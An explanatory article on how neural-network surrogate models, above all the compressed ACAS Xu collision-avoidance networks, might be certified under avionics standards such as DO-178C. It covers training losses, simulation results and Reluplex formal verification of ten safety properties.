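# Certifying neural-network surrogate models in safety-critical avionics

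## How avionics software is approved, and why a trained network does not fit

In avionics, a surrogate model is a neural network that engineers train to reproduce an existing function, called the reference function. The reference function may be a table of precomputed answers, an algorithm or a physical simulation. It works on the ground but needs too much memory or time for the aircraft's computer. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose lookup tables researchers have compressed into small neural networks.

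Before a manufacturer can use such a network in a certified aircraft, an aviation authority must accept the evidence for it. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Both rely on standards designed for hand-written programs. Engineers state what the software must do, programmers write code that does it, and reviewers trace each piece of code back to the requirement it meets. A training algorithm produces only a long list of numbers, which reviewers cannot trace to requirements in this way. Approval therefore depends on what other evidence could serve the same purpose, and on how much of it the authorities require for a given degree of danger.

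### From the severity of a failure to a design assurance level

Engineers first list the ways a function could fail and grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large transport aeroplanes, sets out five grades and gives each a tolerable probability. The development standards assign each of these grades a letter, called the design assurance level (DAL).

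| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people; a crew too burdened to perform reliably | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
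| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |

The figures are orders of magnitude, and the FAA does not ask the applicant to calculate one for minor failures. For catastrophic failures, the applicant must meet the figure and also show that no single failure can cause the catastrophe.

Such probabilities suit pumps and circuit boards, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out. It fails because of mistakes in it, and a mistake will recur whenever the same conditions do. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) point out that the safety assessment gives software no failure rate. Their report, *AFE 87*, is the final report of a machine-learning project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The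 assessment instead rests on the assumption that if the developers follow the process for the assigned level, a design error in the software will not contribute to the hazard. The level determines how much work the developers must do, and everyone who later relies on the software treats that work as grounds for confidence. If the work stops being good evidence about the software, the safety assessment has no failure rate to use in its place.

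The FAA circular allows exhaustive testing for simple systems with few functions. For complex or highly integrated systems, engineers may be unable to determine every state the system can enter, or there may be too many tests to run. They therefore rely on development assurance, which puts trust in the development process and is more rigorous when a failure would be more severe.

Three industry documents cover different parts of development. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems. (The FAA's circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), recognises the previous revision, ARP4754A.) Under ARP4754B, engineers identify hazards, write and validate the system requirements, and assign a level to each function. They then assign a level to each software and hardware item that carries out the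 function, taking account of redundancy in the design. DO-178C governs how developers build the software items, and DO-254 does the same for electronic hardware. A surrogate model normally runs as software, so most of the difficulties arise under DO-178C.

### What DO-178C requires

RTCA, a standards body, published the first version of DO-178 in 1982, and a joint committee with its European counterpart EUROCAE finished the current version, DO-178C, in 2011. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard, Holloway and Graydon (2018) trace the present software levels to the 1992 revision, which tied them to the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on an aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C, which is not law, as one way of showing compliance. An applicant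 who uses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. EASA has closely harmonised guidance. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, counts 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification, and fewer apply at lower levels.

Suppose a system must sound a warning when the aircraft is low, slow and has its wheels up. That sentence is a high-level requirement. Developers refine it into low-level requirements that are detailed enough to code from, specifying which altitude counts as low, which airspeed counts as slow, and how often to check. A programmer then writes the code, including a line that amounts to "if low and slow and wheels up, sound the warning". Trace records link the high-level requirement to the low-level ones, the low-level ones to the code, and all of them to the tests, in both directions. A reviewer can use these records to find the line that implements the requirement,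 or to trace that line back to the reason it exists.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. They include both normal and abnormal inputs, and they check that every requirement has a test. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. Statement coverage measures how many lines ran, and decision coverage measures how many branching points went both ways. The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies at level A. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) explains how to reach it. Every condition in a decision must take both values, and testers must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. The wheels warning has three conditions and needs four tests, one with all three true and three in which exactly one is false.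 Trying every combination would take eight. With ten conditions joined in the same way, MC/DC needs 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Coverage also reveals code that no requirement calls for. If an extra branch silenced the warning on Sundays, tests written from the requirements would probably not run it, and the coverage report would show it as untested. The developers would then have to explain the branch or remove it. Redman and colleagues describe the whole scheme as support for two claims, that the software correctly does what its designers intended and that it does nothing else. The second claim depends on being able to inspect the program's internal structure.

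### A network small enough to work out by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The commonest choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

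ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs over many examples and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the difference. For avionics, the developers then freeze the weights and biases so that they do not change in flight.

Take as the reference function the vertical separation between two aircraft at altitudes x₁ and x₂, in thousands of feet. The right answer is the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|. A network with two hidden neurons and no biases reproduces it exactly:

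h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

With the aircraft at 3 and 1, h₁ is 2, h₂ is ReLU(−2) = 0, and the output y is 2, or 2,000 feet.

Suppose training stopped slightly short and left the weight on x₁ in the second neuron at −0.9 instead of −1. The test still passes, because h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2.7) is still zero. But with the aircraft at 30 and 31, the first neuron gives zero, the second gives ReLU(31 − 27) = 4, and the network outputs a separation of 4,000 feet when the true separation is 1,000.

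A coverage tool would not have detected the fault. The program behind any such network is a short loop that, for each neuron, multiplies, adds, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The test at 3 and 1 runs every line of that loop. It also takes both branches of the "if", since one neuron's sum is positive and the other's is negative. Because the "if" has only one condition, this satisfies MC/DC too, so the faulty network reaches full coverage at the strictest level with one test.

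Larger networks behave the same way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input gave 100% coverage. They argue that this happens because a network's control flow is trivial and its behaviour lies in the weights, which the coverage measures ignore. An applicant can therefore meet the coverage objective while learning almost nothing about the network.

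### How the other objectives fare

In the two-neuron network, a reader can see what each weight is for. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons and thousands of weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the traceability objectives are unachievable for a trained model. Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, goes further in his talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* and calls them irrelevant, because neither a neuron nor a line of the network's code represents a design choice. Calling the objectives unachievable might lead researchers to look for better tracing methods, but if they are irrelevant, other evidence that training has added nothing unwanted should replace them.

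Developers can still write high-level requirements for a neural network, such as a maximum error, but training data replace the more detailed requirements below them. Redman and colleagues argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. It may have gaps, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the aircraft will meet. An engineer can infer from a written specification how the system should behave in a case nobody tested, whereas training examples give no such assurance about the cases between them.

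A neural network can still be tested against its high-level requirements, and any serious proposal for certifying one includes a great deal of this testing. The difficulty is in inferring from the tests how the network will behave on untested inputs. When a tester can see that a program treats all altitudes below 1,000 feet alike, a few tests can stand for the whole range. A ReLU network has no such visible ranges. Each neuron is either on or off, and every combination of on and off gives its own formula for the output. Only some of the combinations can occur, but there are still far too many to read. Longer testing cannot make up the difference at the most critical level, because a failure that happens once in 10⁹ hours happens, on average, once in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Redman and colleagues, drawing on an older analysis by Butler and Finelli, regard it as practically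 infeasible to reach the confidence that safety-critical functions need by testing alone.

A trained network's weights might be approved under DO-178C's existing category for data files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues think this is practical for small, simple parameter sets but impossible for large networks that no human can interpret, so they do not pursue this approach.

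The approach they do propose works only up to level D. Engineers train the network as part of system development, then give it to the software team as a design model to be coded like any other. The network then counts as low-level requirements. At level D the objectives for low-level requirements and source code do not apply, so developers need not meet the ones that a network cannot satisfy, but they must still test against the high-level requirements. On this reading, a developer can satisfy every level D objective under existing rules. The argument seems sound, but it depends on those objectives not applying. Level D involves little scrutiny of the inside of any program, and Cofer describes it as treating the software as a black box and not addressing unintended function. At level C the objectives for low-level requirements and source code do apply, and the approach offers no way to meet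 the ones that a network cannot satisfy.

### The concerns that industry put on record

The 2020 AFE 87 report lists eight certification concerns. They include lost traceability and uninformative coverage, as well as several that do not come from DO-178C's paperwork. A network can react wrongly to a slight change in its input, and Redman and colleagues saw only limited means of proving that it will not. Developers cannot collect data for every emergency, so they may have to restrict the network to the conditions its training and verification covered. If the training data come from a simulator, someone must first show that the simulator is accurate over the full range of foreseeable conditions. Cameras and other sensors degrade in bad weather and with age. Networks that keep adapting in service raise doubts about repeatability, and the project expected the first commercial uses to involve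 only networks fixed before delivery. A network seldom gets every item right even on its test data, so a safety analyst has to assume that it will sometimes fail.

That last assumption also affects how designers use redundancy. They commonly run the same program on several independent computers so that the function remains available if one fails. This protects against hardware faults and makes sense as long as everyone trusts the program, but three copies of a faulty network will make the same mistake at the same moment. Redman and colleagues therefore suggest that redundancy schemes may need to change too, and they judge the existing guidance necessary but insufficient for machine learning.

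A joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019 came to much the same view. On 30 April 2021 it published one statement of concerns under two numbers, as SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021). The document analyses gaps in the current software, hardware and system standards. According to Warwick's report for Aviation Week, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concludes that those standards are not adequate for safety-critical uses of artificial intelligence and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns, most of which would be familiar to a reader of AFE 87: whether the training data are sufficient, unintended behaviour, and models that people cannot interpret. Another is that developers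 describe a model's performance in statistical terms, so the safety analysis and monitoring of the conventional systems that receive its output have to account for that uncertainty.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns in the two reports. So the remaining disagreement is over what should fill the gap that DO-178C leaves. EASA proposes learning assurance, a set of planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a training process.

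### Why a surrogate model is a special case

Both reports had to cover machine learning in general, including networks that detect runways or other aircraft in camera images. For these perception models, the gap starts at the first step, the specification. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and nobody has a complete answer. The correct output is defined only by the labels people give to individual pictures, and no formula gives it for a new picture.

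A surrogate model has a reference function, a formula that gives the required output for any input in the operational design domain (the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work). Engineers can query this function as often as they like, so they can generate more training data where the data are sparse and check the network's outputs without a human labeller. They can also write a testable requirement, such as a maximum difference between the network's output and the reference function's.

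The inputs also tend to be few. If a function takes five numbers and engineers choose 40 values for each, there are 40⁵, or about 102 million, combinations, which an ordinary computer can work through. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades to a pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Cofer makes a similar distinction. For functions where alternatives already exist and a network merely saves memory or computing time, he thinks it may be possible to demonstrate that the network does nothing unintended. He contrasts these with perception, where neural networks are strongest and hardest to verify. For networks with a handful of well-bounded numerical inputs, he holds that a case could be made even at level A, given mathematical proof or extremely dense test data.

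A surrogate model's weights are as untraceable as those of any other network, and coverage of its code is as uninformative, so the traditional evidence is still missing. However, the model's outputs can be checked against the reference function. Comparing them with |x₁ − x₂| over a sweep of altitude pairs would have exposed the weight of −0.9 almost at once. Even a dense sweep leaves gaps between its points, though, and the network's output can be wrong there.

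Comparing the network with its reference function also cannot show whether the function itself is correct. DO-178C does not address this problem, because it starts from requirements that the system engineers have already validated. Holloway and Graydon list this dependence on system requirements, and on a separate safety process, among their main observations about the standard. Under the FAA circular, too, developers must validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and separately verify that the design meets them. If a collision-avoidance table holds "clear of conflict" where the aircraft should climb, a perfect surrogate model will issue the same advisory and pass every fidelity test.

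An applicant therefore has to provide separate evidence that the reference function is safe, then show that the surrogate model stays close enough to it for that evidence to apply to the surrogate too. "Close enough" is hard to define because a network that disagrees with its table on one input in a thousand may do so where the difference is harmless or where two aircraft are about to collide.

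## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables compressed into neural networks

The ACAS Xu neural networks, now a standard test case for neural network verification, were created to solve a storage problem. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems newer than TCAS, which large airliners already carry. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns, and the turning logic needs a much larger table.

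### How engineers compute the table

The system describes an encounter with seven variables. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft.

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from the ownship to the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
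| v_own | Speed of the ownship |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder |
| τ | Seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

ACAS Xu selects one of five advisories once a second: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

Engineers compute when to issue each advisory, rather than writing rules for it, by modelling the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action taken and chance. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe the calculation for two open-source systems that they modelled on early versions of ACAS X. The designer supplies a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) that this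 action leads to state s′ a second later. The rewards are mostly penalties for alerts, for reversing the direction of a turn, and for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

A computer then sets every score Q(s, a) to zero and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in each. An advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the average score of the states it may lead to, assuming the best choice in each. The discount factor γ ensures that the scores converge. Engineers compute the scores on the ground and store the final values in a lookup table.

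As a simplified example, suppose a near mid-air collision scores −100 and an order to turn scores −1, ignoring the discount. If flying straight carries a 5% risk of a near mid-air collision, it scores −5. If turning cuts the risk to 1%, it scores −1 − 1 = −2, so the system orders the turn. But if flying straight carries only a 1.5% risk, it scores −1.5, so the system issues "clear of conflict" even though turning would be safer. The table accepts some extra risk to reduce nuisance alerts, and a neural network that copied it perfectly would do the same.

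In flight, the sensors rarely place an encounter exactly on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. Because the sensors are also imprecise, the system looks up several likely states and adds their scores, weighted by probability. It can also combine the scores for several intruders. A compressed version therefore has to reproduce the scores as well as the best-scoring advisory.

### Why the table does not fit

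Each variable multiplies the number of states, so doubling the number of grid values for each of the five horizontal geometry and speed variables would make the table 2⁵ = 32 times as large.

The full ACAS Xu table for turns takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) started from a version 180 times smaller, from which engineers had removed grid points where the scores changed smoothly. It still had 120 million states with five scores each, and those 600 million scores take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each.

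The published version of the system has a different grid. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe five tables for turns, one for each previous advisory. Each table has 10 values of τ, 41 of ρ, 39 each of θ and ψ, and 12 of each speed, or about 90 million states. Each takes up 944 megabytes, and the five total 4.7 gigabytes.

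Modern memory chips hold this much easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted to run the system on existing avionics and judged that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough. Conventional methods were either too large or too inaccurate. The 2016 team tried "origami" compression, which folds the table along its symmetries and merges parts that are nearly alike. The most faithful version preserved the best advisory in 99.66% of states but took up 813 megabytes, and the coarsest still took up 173. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes changed more than 6% of the advisories.

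### Training a network to keep the table's choices

The 2016 team's surrogate model was a single ReLU network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters. It took the seven variables as input and produced five scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size.

Regression networks are normally trained to minimize mean squared error, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. This suits the ACAS Xu table poorly because the best two scores are often close together. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn 10.0 and clear of conflict 9.9. A network that outputs 10.1 and 9.8 still picks the turn, but one that outputs 9.9 and 10.0 picks clear of conflict. Both networks are off by 0.1 on each score, so their squared error is the same.

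Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds a penalty for errors that could change the choice. Julian and Kochenderfer give a later version as a formula. Let e be the network's score minus the table's score:

- e², if the network overrates the best advisory or underrates another one
- 40(e² + |e|), if it overrates an advisory that is not the best
- 160(e² + |e|), if it underrates the best advisory

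The last factor is four times the one before it because each state has four inferior advisories and one best advisory. In the example, the first network's loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The second network's loss is 160 × 0.11 + 40 × 0.11 = 22, which is 1,100 times as much.

In 2016, using the asymmetric loss instead of the ordinary one raised the network's agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94% of the states where the table ordered a turn. Over all states, the best advisory changed in 2.07%. The order of the other advisories was less well preserved, since the loss did little to penalize changes in it, and the top two changed in 24% of states. This could matter when the system adds up scores from several possible states or several intruders, because the total can then favor an advisory that was second-best.

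The training data included every state in the table, and the researchers measured fidelity at every state, so the measurement had no sampling error. There was no training data between the grid points, where the table uses the nearest stored entry and the network interpolates smoothly.

### Forty-five small networks

In the 2018 tests, the single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. This was a drawback because the system may have to deal with 30 intruders, with several possible states for each, in the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues first tried deleting the network's least important connections, but the errors had doubled by the time they had removed 60%. They then split the training data by previous advisory and τ and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one of these networks runs at a time, and it was slightly faster than the table lookup.

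The 2018 paper describes networks with 45 neurons in each hidden layer. The set that other researchers use has 50, and it became public with Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper on proving properties of these networks. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, which Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Because the choice of network already fixes two of the seven variables, each network has only five inputs. Its size follows from its layers:

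| Connection | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs to the first hidden layer | 5 × 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Five connections between hidden layers | 5 × 50 × 50 | 5 × 50 | 12,750 |
| Last hidden layer to 5 outputs | 50 × 5 | 5 | 255 |
| Total | | | 13,305 |

Each of the 45 networks has 13,305 parameters, which take up about 53 kilobytes at four bytes each. Together, the networks have 598,725 parameters and need 2.4 megabytes, about the same as the single network they replaced.

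### Results in simulated encounters

The 2016 study tested the table and the single network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, weighted by how likely each encounter was in real airspace. There were 154.6 near mid-air collisions per million encounters with the table and 127.2 with the network. The network also gave fewer alerts and reversed its turns less often.

A surrogate network can outperform the table it replaces because the table is itself an approximation between its grid points. In one encounter, the network issued a left-turn advisory earlier than the table did, early enough to avoid the intruder. Julian and colleagues cautioned that their encounters concentrated on near misses and that the drop in alerts might not hold over a broader set.

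The designers then revised the table to reduce split advisories, in which the system announces "clear of conflict" too early and then has to order another turn. For this revised table, Julian and colleagues ran 10 million encounters with three successive versions of the 45 networks.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
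| Revised table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of networks | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Clear-of-conflict penalty removed from training data | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Online costs included in training | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. One cause was a sudden step in the scores. The designers had added a penalty to the "clear of conflict" advisory whenever a turn was already under way and the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Even far from the intruder, this lowered the score from about zero to −15 or below. A small ReLU network reproduces such a step badly, and fitting it makes the network less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it back to the network's output.

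The other cause was the asymmetric loss. ACAS Xu adjusts its scores in flight with "online costs", which designers use for tuning, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too soon. The loss was designed to preserve the table's choices, but it had pushed the best score up and the others down, so these adjustments were often too small to change which advisory scored best. Comparing the networks' advisories with the table's before applying online costs would not have shown this problem. The researchers corrected it by including the online costs when working out the best advisory, then training the networks towards that advisory.

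The final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table. If all encounters had counted equally, the difference would have been 21 collisions in 10 million encounters, so it is safer to treat the two rates as equal. The networks still reversed direction more often.

### Agreement with a later table

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the public networks, the first for each previous advisory, with the published tables state by state. They separated the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" from those where it is a turn.

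| Network | Agreement where the table gives clear of conflict | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

An overall average would hide most of this difference. If nine states in ten were clear of conflict, the first network would agree with the table in 93.7% of all states, but a program that always output "clear of conflict" would agree in 90% and never avoid a collision. The average also weights a strong turn in place of a weak one the same as a turn in the wrong direction, and a state that aircraft hardly ever reach the same as a common one. Even the 2.07% error of the 2016 network amounts to about 2.5 million states.

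The networks almost certainly did not learn from these tables, so their low agreement on turns is less damning than it looks. Katz and colleagues called the networks an early prototype in 2017, and Julian and Kochenderfer confirm that they came from an early version of the table. For the tables, Boniol and colleagues cite EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020), which appeared more than three years later. The grids also differ. The early table had 120 million states, whereas the published ones have about 450 million. The published tables also have ten values of τ, while the networks have nine.

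The figures therefore mix the errors left by training with any changes that the designers made to the table afterwards. Boniol and colleagues do not discuss the difference in versions and attribute the disagreement to the networks. Their test may also have been too harsh because each network handles a single value of τ, and they do not state whether they tested it only on states with that value. The 90–94% agreement from 2016 is a cleaner measure of fidelity, because it compares a network with its own training table, but it was measured on the large single network. The 2026 figures do show that the public networks could not replace the published tables.

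NASA had an earlier mix-up over reference data. In 1999 it flew an experimental F-15 with a pre-trained network in place of the tables of aerodynamic data that the aircraft's flight controller needed. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights over four weeks, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2, and quoted NASA as saying that the software worked extremely well apart from some overshoot in pitch. This good performance did not reveal that the engineers had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. They realised the mistake only after the flights.

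### Why disagreement need not mean a collision

In the origami tables from 2016, fidelity to the original table was only loosely related to safety. The coarsest table changed the best advisory in 11.6% of states, but its rate of near mid-air collisions was almost the same as the original's (155.4 per million against 154.6). A finer one changed 6% of advisories and had a rate of only 129.6, mainly because it gave more alerts. The system selects an advisory every second, so a later advisory can often make up for an earlier one, and in many states a weak turn works as well as a strong one. But the coarsest table also reversed its turns about 60% more often.

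Applicants who want to rely only on agreement with the table can remove the disagreements, either by adding a safety net that stores the correct output wherever the network is wrong or by encoding the table exactly in a decision diagram. Otherwise, they need evidence about what happens over a whole encounter.

Simulation supplies some of that evidence but can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran searched for collisions with the public networks under favorable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They found collisions within a minute. In one, a fast intruder came up behind a slower ownship that was already moving out of its path, and the network's advisories turned the ownship back into it. Safety studies usually compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can do well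 on that measure while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations to see whether they would find the same failures. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging vertically, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 0.07 collisions on average, so about 14 batches in 15 would contain none. In 150 million such encounters, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, while their search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

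These collisions count against the networks, but they do not show that compression was the cause, because Bak and Tran did not test the original table in the same encounters. In one case, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came within the system's range of about 60,760 feet, which was already too late. The system issues no turn beyond that range, so a perfect copy of the table could have failed the same way.

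## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Simulated encounters and state-by-state comparisons test a network only at individual inputs. Katz and colleagues argued that even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out faulty outputs for the inputs in between.

Formal verification checks a whole region of inputs at once. An engineer states a property, for example that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. It may find one, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

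### Each neuron is a choice between two cases

Every ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once a verifier picks a case for each neuron, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the region breaks the property.

The two-neuron altitude network, with its faulty weight of −0.9, is small enough to verify by hand. In thousands of feet, its equations are:

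z₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₂ − 0.9x₁, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

One example property is that the output is less than 1,500 feet whenever two aircraft below 40,000 feet are within 1,000 feet of each other vertically. A counterexample would need x₁ − x₂ to be between −1 and 1, and y to be at least 1.5. Each of the two neurons can be active or inactive, so there are four cases to check.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Formula for y | Largest y in the region |
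|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₂ − 0.9x₁ | 4.9 |
| On | On | 0.1x₁ | 4 |

The last two cases contain counterexamples, so the property is false. With the weight corrected to −1, y cannot exceed 1 in any case, which proves the property for every pair of altitudes in the region, including untested ones.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of them by putting off the choice. It treats z and h as separate variables, lets them disagree for a while, and repairs the disagreements one by one. On the faulty network, the search could go like this:

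1. Every variable starts at zero. A counterexample needs y ≥ 1.5, so Reluplex raises y to 1.5.
2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, it raises h₂ to 1.5.
3. Now h₂ is 1.5 but z₂ is still 0, which no ReLU would produce, so it raises z₂ to 1.5.
4. It needs altitudes for which x₂ − 0.9x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ − x₁ is at most 1. The values x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 6 satisfy both.

At these altitudes z₁ is −1 and h₁ is 0, so all the constraints are satisfied. Reluplex has found that the network outputs 1,500 feet for aircraft at 5,000 and 6,000 feet, without splitting either neuron into cases.

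Sometimes the repairs keep undoing one another, so Reluplex can split a neuron into two cases, on and off. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it did this only after repairing the neuron five times. It also kept narrowing the possible range of each variable, which often settles whether a neuron is on or off without a split. For instance, if x₁ is between 30 and 31 and x₂ is between 10 and 11, z₁ is at least 19 and z₂ is at most −16, so the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest.

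Reluplex outperformed five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the five solvers answered none of the queries, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

No known method is fast on every network, however. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete by building networks out of logic puzzles. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

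1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for each of n such conditions and add up the results, and the total reaches n only if some input satisfies all the conditions together. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach n would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

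### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 public networks. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each time in the table below is the total for all the networks in that row, excluding runs that Reluplex failed to finish.

| | Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
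| 2 | In the same region, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, false on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the ownship, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on all | 3 hours |
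| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the advisory is clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False | 11 hours |
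| 9 | If the intruder is nearby, the advisory is a strong left turn, even after a weak right | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, found counterexamples to 36 and timed out on five. The finished runs together took about ten days of computing time.

A counterexample does not always indicate a fault in the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. After a turn, they may therefore rate clear of conflict badly even when the intruder is far away. Boniol and colleagues later found that the original lookup tables also violate some of the ten properties. The counterexample to property 8 was more useful because it confirmed a discrepancy between the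 network and its lookup table that had already appeared in simulation. The developers planned to retrain the network.

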